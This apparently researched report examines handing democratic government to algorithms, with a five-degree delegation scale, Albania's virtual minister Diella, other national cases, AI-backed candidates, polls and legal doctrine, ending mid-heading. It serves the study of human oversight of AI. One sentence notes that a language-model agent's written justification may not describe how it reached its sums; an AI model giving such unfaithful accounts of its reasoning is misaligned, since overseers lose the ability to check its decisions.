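# Delegating democratic government to algorithms, and the human roles that would remain

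## What does it mean to delegate government to an algorithm?

Algocracy, or government by algorithm, is government in which algorithms make or largely determine public decisions. An algorithm here is any procedure that a computer carries out, from a one-line formula to a program that reads documents and writes replies. As early as 1962, the Soviet scientist Alexander Kharkevich proposed a computer network for controlling the planned economy. Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's government in Chile built Project Cybersyn to help officials manage the country's economy, though the officials still made the decisions. A newer proposal would let software make them, and in 2025 Albania gave an AI system the title of minister. How much letting software decide would change a democracy depends on how many decisions its voters already leave to other people.

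### The chain of delegation

Citizens in a modern democracy leave nearly all of the work of government to others. In *On Democracy*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (2015) puts elected officials first among the institutions of a modern democracy. The constitution gives them control over policy, and citizens choose them in frequent and fair elections. Those officials then delegate most of the work. Kaare Strøm's essay *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* analyses this arrangement using agency theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it. A book with the same title compares 17 West European countries from 1945 onwards and divides the chain of delegation into four steps: voters delegate to representatives, parliament to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to its individual members, and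 ministers to civil servants.

Some links in the chain have more control over the next than others. Voters elect legislators and can refuse to re-elect them, but in most countries they cannot give them binding instructions between elections. Legislators have more control over a cabinet, since they can question it, reject its budget and remove it with a vote of no confidence. A prime minister can usually dismiss a minister immediately. Ministers can give civil servants detailed instructions but can rarely sack them at will, because most officials hold permanent posts. *Democracy and Bureaucracy* describes the hierarchical chain of command that has to make up for this, which is meant to make the organisation carry out the policy of whoever is at the top. These powers vary by country. Many prime ministers can threaten legislators with an early election, for instance, but Norway's parliament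 cannot be dissolved early. Accountability runs back along the same chain, with civil servants answering to ministers, ministers to parliament, and legislators to voters.

*Polyarchy and Participation* (Krouse, 1982) sets out three criteria by which Dahl once judged ways of making decisions, and they help explain why citizens would hand over so much that they could in principle decide for themselves. A method should match people's own choices, draw on special competence where the matter calls for it, and not waste people's time. The last two criteria favour delegation even when the first counts against it. People who argue for handing a public decision to an algorithm usually appeal to the same two, saying that the machine is better at the task and that it saves effort.

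Delegation does not always oblige the agent to do what the principal wants. The legal scholar Brian Flanagan (2024), in *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy*, compares legislators with other people who act on someone's behalf. A doctor may not operate on a patient against her wishes, but a trustee may sell property over the beneficiary's objections. Elected representatives have some of the trustee's freedom. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century member of parliament for Bristol, voted to lower barriers to Irish trade although his electors objected. Few people would call that undemocratic, partly because his electors could replace him.

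### Delegation and alienation

The rest of this report relies on the distinction between delegating authority and alienating it. Delegation means giving another agent power to decide while keeping the practical ability to take that power back. Authority is alienated when the giver can no longer take it back.

The distinction comes from Dahl, whose *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) made "control of the agenda" one of five conditions of a democratic process, alongside effective participation, equal votes, enlightened understanding and the inclusion of adults. This condition requires that citizens have the final say over which matters they decide democratically. On Flanagan's reading, citizens either vote on a matter or delegate it to another body and keep the right to take it back. Dahl had warned in his 1979 essay "Procedural Democracy" that "what begins as delegation might end as alienation."

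Flanagan gives the example of a people that installs an autocrat for an indefinite period. As long as the citizens like what the autocrat does, an observer could not tell from the decisions whether this is delegation or alienation, but the difference appears once they change their minds.

Dahl can be read in two ways on how much delegated power citizens must be able to take back. On the weaker reading, which Flanagan finds in the earlier work, they need only be able to withdraw the power they lent. In *On Democracy*, Flanagan suggests, Dahl seems to ask that citizens also be able to call back any particular issue, at any time, and vote on it themselves. A law that let voters dismiss an algorithm every five years but never change its individual decisions would satisfy the weaker reading but not the stronger one. Most existing states would also have trouble meeting the stronger one, since it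 seems to call for referendums and citizens' initiatives as a regular part of government, and Dahl himself doubted that direct democracy could work on a national scale.

### Five degrees, and one hospital budget

A government can delegate a decision to a computer to different degrees, from a minister who glances at a computer forecast to a computer that nobody can overrule. Five degrees are enough to describe this range, and an invented example shows how they differ. In the example, a country spends 10 billion euros a year on its hospitals and divides the money among eight regions. Parliament sets the total, and the law lets the health minister decide how to divide it. The ministry now acquires a system that estimates what each region will need.

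| Degree | Who proposes the division | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system informs | Civil servants, with its forecast in hand | The minister | The minister, or parliament | The minister |
| The system drafts | The system | The minister, by signing or amending | The minister, or parliament | The minister |
| The system decides subject to veto | The system | The system, unless the minister objects within 30 days | The minister within 30 days, parliament by a new law after that | The minister, for letting it stand |
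| The system decides alone under a revocable mandate | The system | The system | Nobody, for a single year; parliament can end the mandate | Parliament, for the mandate only |
| The system holds final authority | The system | The system | Nobody | Nobody |

Suppose the system finds that an ageing coastal region needs 200 million euros more and the capital 200 million less. If the system only informs, an official considers this finding alongside other documents. The official may know that the region cannot recruit the nurses the money would pay for, and may advise the minister to move only half the sum.

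Once the system drafts the allocation, the minister starts from eight figures that already add up to 10 billion. Her legal position is unchanged, but if she wants to give 50 million back to the capital, she has to take it from another region and explain to that region why she departed from the calculation.

Under a veto arrangement, an algorithm's decision takes effect if the official responsible does nothing. For example, if a minister is busy with a strike and lets the 30-day veto period pass, the algorithm's transfer of funds goes ahead.

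An algorithm with a revocable mandate is in a similar position to an independent central bank, which sets interest rates without the government's approval, under a statute that the legislature can amend. If a hospital in the capital closes a ward because of the algorithm's decision, the mayor can complain to the minister, but she can truthfully reply that she had no part in it. Parliament can intervene only by abolishing or rewriting the whole scheme, which is a lot of work for one ward. It will therefore accept many decisions that it would have changed if it could have changed them individually.

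Giving the system final authority differs in kind from all of this, because it is alienation by design. The constitution might name the system and forbid repeal, or the system might control the payments so that no official could stop them. The division would then stand no matter whom voters in the capital elected.

It can also happen further up the table without any change in the law. Suppose the ministry works for ten years with a system that drafts, and in that time loses the statisticians who used to prepare the division by hand. The minister may still reject the system's figures, but she has nobody to produce others, and hospitals need their money in January. The system now comes close to deciding alone, even though its formal role is still to draft, so a test of real control has to examine more than who signs.

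### Algocracy, technocracy and office automation

The sociologist A. Aneesh developed the concept of "algocracy" in his 2006 book *Virtual Migration* to describe a way of organising in which information technology itself limits how far people can take part in public decisions. He distinguished it from bureaucracy, which works through legal rules, and from markets, which work through prices. People sometimes use the term more broadly for any government that relies heavily on computers.

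Delegating government to an algorithm most closely resembles technocracy, rule by human experts. The claim that the wise should rule is ancient, and in passages that Krouse quotes, Dahl called rule by an elite of exceptional knowledge and virtue the greatest challenge to democracy, both historically and in the present. Krouse objected that Dahl had left himself poorly equipped to answer this challenge. If competence and economy of effort justify handing decisions over, they also justify handing them to an enlightened despot who offers enough of both. Anyone who wants to resist rule by a very capable machine on those grounds alone faces the same difficulty.

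In other respects, the machine and the expert differ. A parliamentary committee can summon an economist and ask her what she left out. Her colleagues may disagree with her in public, and she has a reputation and a salary to lose. Because officials have these things to lose, dismissing a bad one also gives the others a reason to take care. Switching off a bad program only removes it, unless the people who built it also stand to lose something.

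The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, published the essay *Digital Technology and Government* after the 2018 midterm elections. The essay maintains that behind every digital system is a human designer, owner or controller who sets its moral direction or fails to. If that is right, much algocracy is an indirect form of technocracy, in which the experts work at a software company instead of a ministry. The essay weakens this claim, however, by conceding that engineers may be unable to explain why some learning systems reach the results they do. It sees a strong argument in principle for keeping such systems out of public administration altogether.

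Ordinary office automation can be set aside at first. A computer that pays the eight regions the sums the minister has fixed only carries out the minister's decision. A rough test of whether a program makes decisions itself is whether a different but equally lawful program would have left somebody better or worse off. The answer is no for the payment program and plainly yes for the program that estimates need. The Berggruen Institute lists water supply, traffic, tax compliance, property records and social security among the routine tasks that software could take over without controversy in principle, and distinguishes them from moral and political decisions about vital goods and personal liberty. Several of the listed tasks are less clearly routine than the essay implies, because somebody has to choose which taxpayers an audit program singles out and which neighbourhood waits longer at traffic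 lights.

### Rules, scores and agents

The word "algorithm" also covers tools that have little in common beyond running on a computer. The oldest kind is a fixed rule. For example, Parliament could legislate that 70 per cent of hospital funding follows population and 30 per cent follows the number of residents over 75, and any citizen could check the result with a calculator. Such rules become stricter when software enforces them. A Berggruen Institute essay gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot exceed the speed limit, whereas a human driver could break it and risk a fine. The essay borrows an analogy from the lawyer Lawrence Lessig, comparing the software limit to a locked door and the legal limit to a sign that forbids entry.

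To make a statistical score, developers feed past cases into a program, which finds which features went together with which outcomes and then gives each new case a number. NarxCare, which combines prescription records from various American states, produces an overdose risk score for patients in this way. A score for hospital need might be based on past admissions. A region with few hospitals admits few patients, so the score could then underestimate illness there, even though no one wrote that error into the program. Checking the score means comparing its predictions with what happened and asking whether the outcome it predicts is the one that matters.

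A language-model agent is a program built around a model trained on enormous quantities of text. It takes instructions in ordinary words, reads documents, uses other software and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. An agent given the hospital budget could read the eight regional directors' reports, request missing figures, write a division with a justification for each sum and, if it had access, send the payment orders. It can take account of the nurses the coast cannot recruit, which the formula leaves out and the score would include only if its makers had thought of it. But nobody specified in advance how much weight it should give that shortage. It may divide the budget differently on a second run, and its written justification may not describe how it arrived at the sums. The Berggruen essay, which assumed that AI would go on developing in narrow domains, treated the election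 of robots to parliament as a remote prospect. That assumption is much weaker now that agents accept almost any task someone can put into words.

The degree of delegation depends on the role a government gives a system, not on the kind of system it is. Even a simple formula would hold final authority if the constitution put it beyond amendment. The most capable agent would be only a source of information if officials did no more than read its memos.

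### Two routes

Authority could pass to such systems by two routes. On the open route, somebody proposes the transfer and people vote on it, through a referendum, a constitutional amendment, an ordinary statute, or the election of a candidate who promises to follow all of a named system's recommendations. In a more radical version, which the Berggruen Institute attributes to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, AI systems that know a citizen's values and circumstances would vote on her behalf hundreds or thousands of times a day. An open transfer has a known date and a written text, so opponents can campaign against it and its drafters can include an expiry clause. But a single vote can also alienate authority, giving it up with no means of taking it back, as when people elect an autocrat they cannot remove.

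Governments can also delegate gradually, without deciding to do so at any single moment. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) observes that governments already use AI to help decide where resources go, and that courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems increasingly rely on it to make decisions. A ministry can adopt such a tool with a purchase order. In the hospital case, it might buy the forecasting system one year and let it fill in the draft table two years later, because civil servants were already copying its figures. A spending review might then remove the posts of the people who used to check them. Each step is small, and an official could defend it on grounds of competence or economy. Some steps may take place outside the state. The Berggruen Institute points out that private firms' algorithms help determine who gets insurance,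 credit and work, and that people mistake these for merely commercial matters although they govern access to social goods.

When a country delegates government to an algorithm by open vote, its laws show roughly how much it has chosen to delegate. But when the transfer is gradual, the law may still describe a minister who decides with the help of a forecast, even though she has not changed a figure in years.

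## What has been tried, and do voters want it?

No electorate has yet voted to hand a field of government to an AI system. Albania came closest to an open transfer on 11 September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced the cabinet for his fourth term. It included a virtual minister for artificial intelligence named Diella, the Albanian word for "sun".

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents, and appeared as a smiling woman in traditional dress. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), as minister it would manage and award all public contracts, and Rama said that taking people out of the bidding process would make tenders "100% free of corruption".

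Albania had good reason to want this. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) lists several former ministers in prison or on trial, a jailed mayor of Tirana and a former deputy prime minister on the run. The European Commission has repeatedly called corruption in public purchasing a major obstacle to the country joining the European Union, which Rama has promised by 2030. In a *New York Times* interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama said that technology has no friends, does not accept coffees and does not fear reprisals, whereas Albania is a "country of cousins" where strictly fair dealing is hard. He claimed only that nobody could bribe or frighten Diella, not that it would judge bids better than an honest expert, which sets his argument apart from the usual appeals to competence and saved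 effort.

If the government had carried out the promise in full, Diella would have reached the fourth of the five degrees of delegation, in which an algorithm decides alone under a revocable mandate. Rama could still have switched it off, but a construction firm that lost a road contract would have had no official to ask for an explanation.

The legal texts were much more modest. President Bajram Begaj issued a decree appointing Rama as prime minister on 12 September and another appointing the cabinet on 15 September. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), both also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister of artificial intelligence, "Diella". They gave the program no power, and legal authority over tenders stayed with the people and institutions that already had it.

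Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down these provisions, arguing that the president had invented a new kind of ministry. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality and said the decrees had not made it a member of the Council of Ministers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the judges found they could not review the arrangement on the grounds the deputies had chosen, and did not declare it constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

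So the world's first AI minister is, in the view of the highest court to consider the matter, not a minister.

### What Diella has decided

There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded any tenders. Five months after the appointment, the Albanian IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the reporter Rashela Shehu that outsiders did not know whether Diella had been trained as an independent system. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) concluded that it was still a chatbot working within set limits. In August 2026 Rama said it would "eventually" help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted that the government had still not explained how. A first-anniversary report by the Spanish news agency EFE, published by ABC Color as *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella,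 la ministra creada con IA* (2026), found that Diella's role in tenders was unclear and that the project was still in development.

Diella demonstrably helps people obtain documents. In November 2026 the government had the avatar present its usage figures in a video, which *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces. The figures were more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and over 160,000 electronically sealed documents issued with Diella's help. A new version, 4.0, lets people ask for a document in ordinary language instead of searching for the right form, and handles about 20,000 interactions a day. Nobody independent appears to have checked these numbers. Even if they are right, this is office automation, since any working program should issue the same birth certificate for a given person.

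In the autumn of 2025 Rama had presented the absence of a named person accountable for decisions as the main attraction of his idea. A year later he had abandoned the substance of that idea. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that Albania had not acted to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. He said that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy" and that every decision with a public effect must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account.

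In November Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing. A specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, will plan and run procurement for central ministries and others, with advice from the procurement arm of the United Nations. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an official account of the launch, technology will support every stage of the process, but decision-making "will remain human". Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on particular procurement processes. In *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he concedes that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process will not be closed off on Diella's screen, and losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand.

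On this description, the two systems will inform officials or, at most, draft for them. The government has not said publicly whether purchasing officers will receive a list of suspicious documents or a ranking of the bids with a winner at the top. If they receive a list, the system only informs them, and they still have to compare the bids themselves. A ranking would be a draft decision, because the officers would start from a finished answer, like the minister in the hospital example.

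### The agency that built it

Diella comes from Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian). The agency runs e-Albania and the state's databases and IT systems, and buys a good deal of technology to do so. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest.

The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published an account of the case in the summer of 2026. According to IntelliNews's summary, prosecutors accuse the agency's director and deputy director of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of it cash hidden in wine boxes. They have also charged two owners of technology companies. Courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. At the time of that report, the investigation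 was still running and prosecutors had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

It would be unfair, then, to say that a corrupt contract produced the anti-corruption minister. The case still matters because Rama argued that software has no cousins, and the people who maintain it do. Those people also feed it data and verify its results, as the digital expert Erjon Curraj points out in *OCCRP*, an Albanian digest of the investigation.

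Another allegation in the file suggests that a program might detect little of how a tender is rigged. Prosecutors suspect that the criminal group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped in August 2025. He says his captors put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Even a perfectly impartial program scoring the bids in those tenders could have confirmed the wrong winner, because the paperwork would not have recorded why a complaint was withdrawn.

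Software could still help against corruption. A program that compares thousands of contracts could well flag a firm that keeps winning with the only valid bid, a pattern an overworked auditor would miss. But its operator would need to be independent of the agencies whose contracts it examines, and in Albania the agency that runs the system was itself a large buyer under investigation. One Facebook user, whom Tirana Times quoted in the first week, foresaw the political risk that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

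The avatar led to a second court case. The actor Anila Bisha says she signed a contract in December 2024 letting the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She was watching the cabinet presentation with her family when she learned that she had become the face of a minister. She sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the private company that helped produce the avatar and Rama himself for €1 million in damages. The government says the claim is baseless. According to Ta Nea, the Administrative Court in Tirana refused in early 2026 to suspend the avatar immediately but let the main case go ahead. The dispute is chiefly about personal data, but it also shows how casually the government turned a help-desk assistant into a cabinet member, by Bisha's account without telling her.

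### Monarchies, funds and boardrooms

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than Albania in practice, though it is not a democracy. Hereditary rulers govern its seven emirates, and voters cannot remove the federal government. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Its job is to analyse proposals as ministers discuss them and to give technical advice. As an advisory member it has no vote, and the ministers keep legal authority. In April 2025 the government had also announced an office that would use AI to help write and revise laws.

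A more ambitious plan, from April 2026, would move 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The target leaves open how much authority the agents would have. A licensing department could meet it with an agent that collects documents for a clerk, or with one that grants and refuses licences.

Under the plan, the government will assess ministers on how fast they adopt the technology. If a minister's staff find that an agent wrongly refuses one licence in fifty, stopping the roll-out for three months to find out why would put her department behind. If she carries on, the agent will keep wrongly refusing applicants, who cannot vote her out. Judging ministers on speed gives officials a reason to stop checking each result and intervene only when somebody complains, and eventually not to intervene at all. The deadline is in 2028, so it is too early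 to say whether this will happen.

In Kazakhstan, where elections do not threaten those in power, the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board of directors in October 2025. The fund owns much of the country's railways, energy and mining industry. SKAI's role fits the five degrees less neatly than the other cases do. Unlike an adviser's opinion, its vote counts even if nobody adopts its view. That vote will rarely decide the outcome, but it could when the human directors are evenly split. The state can revoke this authority because it still owns the fund and can change the board. A company board is very different from a cabinet, but decisions about a national railway affect the public more than many ministerial decisions do.

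### Candidates with a person behind them

Albanians, Emiratis and Kazakhs had no vote on these systems. Elsewhere, a few people have presented AI systems, or the idea of them, to voters. Election laws generally require a candidate to be a person, so in the cases that reached a ballot, voters were legally choosing a human.

| System | Place and year | Who stood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | New Zealand, from 2017 | Nobody | Never on a ballot |
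| "AI mayor" | Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | 4,013 votes, third place |
| Leader Lars | Denmark, 2022 | Nobody; the Synthetic Party tried to qualify | Too few signatures to stand |
| AI Steve | Brighton Pavilion, United Kingdom, 2024 | Steve Endacott | 179 votes |
| VIC | Cheyenne, United States, 2024 | Victor Miller | 327 votes |
| Gaitana | Colombia, March 2026 | Human candidates in its name | Under 3,000 votes, less than 2 per cent for the Indigenous seat |

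The entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen built SAM, a chatbot that discussed policy with New Zealanders over Facebook Messenger. He hoped to run it in the 2020 election, but the law did not allow a chatbot to stand. Denmark's Synthetic Party was partly an art project. Its founders trained a chatbot, Leader Lars, on the writings of small Danish parties since 1970, reasoning that these expressed what non-voters might want. The resulting programme included a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, well above the average Danish wage. The party needed roughly 20,000 signatures to run in the 2022 general election and fell far short.

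The two candidacies of 2024 differed in how much they would delegate to AI. Endacott, who chaired a company selling AI voice technology, proposed to sit in the House of Commons on behalf of AI Steve. The system would talk to constituents at any hour and turn their suggestions into policies, a panel of local people would approve or reject them, and Endacott would vote accordingly. Despite the publicity about a robot politician, this was closer to direct democracy. Miller promised to let AI make the decisions. If Cheyenne elected him mayor, VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) would read the council papers and decide what to do, and he would carry out its decisions.

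Miller's promise would have put the system at the fourth degree in practice, though legally he would have been a mayor with an unusual adviser. Nothing would have bound him to the promise. He could have overruled VIC on his first day, and residents who had voted for the machine would have had no remedy before the next election. Control could also have shifted to OpenAI, because Miller would have depended on the out-of-state company's model to run VIC. During the campaign, OpenAI acted to block VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning.

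The most recent test is Colombia's Gaitana, whose human candidates sought a seat that the constitution reserves for Indigenous representation. It received less than 2 per cent of the vote, even though a few thousand votes count for more in that contest than they would nationally.

In Japan in 2025, a small party called the Path to Rebirth won no seats in either the Tokyo assembly or the national upper house, and its founder stepped down. His successor, a doctoral student named Koki Okumura, announced that an AI would lead the party with his assistance. He said it would not dictate members' political activities and would focus on matters such as how to distribute the party's resources. Voters had not endorsed this plan, because the party adopted it after its defeats. Another new party, Team Mirai, did win a seat in the same upper-house election. Its founder, the engineer Takahiro Anno, used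 AI to collect and sort large numbers of public comments on his policies, but he ran for office himself and made the decisions. One seat is thin evidence, but it suggests that voters who like technology in politics may prefer a politician who uses AI to one who proposes to follow its decisions.

### What people tell pollsters

Some surveys have found much more support than these tiny votes suggest. In 2019, IE University in Spain asked Europeans whether they favoured letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about running their country. One in four was somewhat or totally in favour, and in the Netherlands the figure was 43 per cent.

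Two years later the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries a different question, and the results were reported around the world. This survey asked whether to reduce the number of national parliamentarians and give those seats to an AI with access to their data. Across Europe 51 per cent approved, with support at 66 per cent in Spain and 59 per cent in Italy. In China 75 per cent approved. In the United Kingdom 69 per cent were opposed, as were 60 per cent in the United States.

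The 2019 and 2021 surveys asked different questions, so they do not show that European support doubled in two years. The first asked about decisions in general and did not specify who would otherwise make them. The second combined two proposals, one of which, having fewer politicians, is popular on its own. In September 2020 Italians voted by about 70 per cent to 30 to cut their parliament from 945 elected members to 600, in a referendum unrelated to AI. An Italian who wanted fewer politicians and had no opinion about algorithms had a good reason to answer yes to the second survey. The results by country also suggest that the surveys did not measure a single underlying wish to be governed by machines. The Dutch were the most supportive in 2019 but among the least supportive in 2021, when 56 per cent of them opposed the proposal.

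Both surveys also predate the chatbots that most people now associate with AI. More recent polling asks about tasks separately and finds less enthusiasm for letting AI govern, though people apparently accept its help in finding things out for the government. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults on what role AI should play in various activities. Around seven in ten accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits, but most said it should play no role in making decisions about how to govern the country.

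Experiments can go further than polls, because researchers can describe the same decision to different people and change only who makes it. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich did this in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020). They gave each of 572 respondents one of three descriptions of how the EU might decide: its politicians decide, as they do now; an AI system decides alone; or the system proposes and the politicians have the final say. The respondents then rated how much say citizens have, how fair and open the procedure is, and how good the decisions are.

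Respondents rated politicians working without AI highest on giving citizens a say, but rated politicians working with an AI system about as highly on procedure and results. They rated an AI system deciding alone lowest, and tended to regard it as illegitimate, as one would expect if people object more to losing human decision-makers than to computers.

Naomi Aoki published a compatible result in 2021 from an experiment in Japan on care plans for older people. Respondents trusted the use of AI more when told that humans remained in the decision loop. But they could not check whether the care worker described would read the plan or merely sign it, and those who preferred Starke and Lünich's mixed arrangement could not check the human role either. A government could win the same approval with an official who never changes anything, so these experiments don't establish whether people are right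 to accept the arrangements they approve of.

### Why the surveys and the votes disagree

In surveys, half of Europeans said they would give parliamentary seats to an AI, yet AI Steve got only 179 votes. This is partly because hardly anybody has had the chance to vote for what the surveys described. Endacott and Miller were little known and had no established party, and such candidates usually do badly whatever they propose. In Brighton, only one candidate could win, so a voter who liked the idea still had reason to choose between the parties with a chance of winning. The result shows that the novelty was not enough to overcome a weak candidacy, but it does not show how many people in Brighton would have approved of an AI member of parliament sitting beside the human one.

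The surveys have the opposite weakness. A respondent can give up a parliamentarian without consequence, and she is probably not thinking of the one who helped her mother with a pension claim. The AI that would take the seat has no record, owner or position on taxes, so she may picture one that is patient, honest, well informed and in agreement with her. A real system on a ballot would have a maker and would make mistakes. Albania's AI minister had an agency, a contract and a borrowed face, and people asked questions about all three.

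Distrust of politicians probably explains much of the rest. Supporting an algorithm in a survey is an easy way to express disgust with the people in office, and Rama's promise of a minister with no cousins to favor appealed to the same feeling. Someone can sincerely hold that view and still vote for a human candidate who promises reform. The experiments partly support this reading, because respondents who were offered AI alongside elected politicians did not ask for the politicians to be removed.

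A fairer test would be a separate vote on a specific transfer, with the system named, its powers written down and a way to end the arrangement. Albanians never had such a vote. They elected Rama in spring 2025 on a promise to take the country into the European Union, and he added Diella to his cabinet in September. Voters who dislike the idea can vote against his government at the next election, but they would also be voting against the rest of its record.

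## Could voters lawfully hand authority to an AI system?

Voters who wanted an AI system to govern them could try electing a person who promises to follow it, having their legislature pass a statute that gives it power to decide, or amending the constitution. Constitutions rarely mention software, so lawyers have to judge whether each route is lawful using older rules about candidates, government agencies and international treaties.

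### Electing someone who promises to obey

An AI system generally cannot stand for election itself. The United States Constitution requires a member of the House of Representatives to be a person who is at least 25 and has been a citizen for seven years. A candidate for the British House of Commons must be an adult with British, Irish or qualifying Commonwealth citizenship. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, a requirement Diella could not have met. The drafters wanted to keep out children and foreigners, but their rules also exclude machines.

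A human candidate who promises to obey an AI system, as Victor Miller did with VIC, is eligible for office but cannot make the promise binding. Most democracies give legislators a free mandate, which means nobody can legally command their votes. Under Article 38 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, members of the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament) represent the whole people, take no orders or instructions and answer only to their conscience. The French constitution makes any binding mandate void. If a member signed a contract with her voters to follow a system's advice and then voted against that advice, her vote would still count and no court would enforce the contract.

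Some Americans have tried to bind their representatives. In 1789 the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to include a right to instruct representatives in what became the First Amendment. In 1996 Missouri's voters changed their state constitution to instruct their members of Congress to work for term limits, and to have the ballot identify members who disregarded the instruction. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in *Cook v. Gralike* (2001). It would presumably also strike down a state law that used the ballot to identify members of Congress who disregarded an AI system's instructions.

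The free mandate doesn't stop a legislator from voluntarily obeying an AI system. A member of the Bundestag who consulted a chatbot before every vote and always followed it would break no constitutional rule, since she may conclude in good conscience that it is wiser than she is. But she would be free to stop following it at any time.

India comes closer to making a party's commitment to follow an AI system enforceable. Under the Tenth Schedule of its constitution, legislators who vote against their party's direction can lose their seats. A party could issue the system's recommendations as directions, so members who voted against them would risk their seats. But the party's leaders would still control the directions and could stop basing them on the system's recommendations.

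Ministers and mayors are less free than legislators to adopt someone else's view wholesale, because statutes often entrust a decision to a particular office-holder's judgement. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), an English judge quashed the minister's refusal to let a company dig gravel from farmland. The minister had written that his policy was to allow such digging only if the agriculture minister did not object. The judge held that the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, although the law gave it to the housing minister. An English minister who announced that she would approve whatever an AI system recommended would be open to the same challenge.

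### Passing a statute

Unlike a campaign promise, a statute would be legally binding. If a legislature gave an AI system the power to decide, ministers would have to respect its decisions until the legislature changed the law. American courts have spent nearly a century on the closest existing question, how far Congress may delegate its powers.

The US Constitution vests "all legislative powers" of the federal government in Congress, and the courts infer from this that Congress cannot give them away, a rule known as the non-delegation doctrine. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has applied it by asking whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. Congress must make clear what general policy the recipient should pursue and where its authority ends. The test is lenient. Courts have accepted an instruction to act in the "public interest", and the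 Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in the 1930s, during the New Deal.

Delegation to private bodies faces a separate limit. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry, because the producers' interests were often opposed to those of the firms they would regulate. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices to a government agency, which could approve, reject or change them.

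The most recent major ruling on both limits, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a government body that, much like the minister who divides the hospital budget, relied on someone else's figures. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund, paid for by telecommunications companies, that subsidises telephone and internet services for poor and rural households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses by the companies' total projected revenue, and every company pays the resulting percentage of its own projected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the percentage was 25.2, so a company expecting 100 million dollars in revenue owed 25.2 million. A private non-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the expenses and adds up the projected revenue for the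 FCC.

Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax and that the FCC had handed this power to a private company. A federal appeals court agreed that the two delegations together were unconstitutional, even if each was lawful separately. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found enough guidance in the statute. It required the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount of money, which set both a minimum and a maximum, and it specified who should benefit and what kinds of service qualified. Consumers' Research wanted a numerical cap as well. Kagan replied that such a rule would strike down a carefully limited statute because it had no number, yet uphold one that had a number but left the agency free to do almost anything.

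The private company's role was lawful because the FCC stayed in charge. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy, must ask the FCC about unclear rules, and must submit its expense estimates at least 60 days before the quarter starts. The FCC reviews the projections, changes them if necessary, and publishes the percentage.

After publication, the FCC has 14 days to make further changes before the percentage is "deemed approved". Consumers' Research said that this let a private company's figures become law if the FCC did nothing. The majority answered that the FCC had already reviewed and adopted the figures before the 14 days began. The ruling therefore does not settle whether an American agency could use a veto like the hospital minister's 30-day one, because nobody in government approves that division beforehand.

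### The argument for regulating by robot

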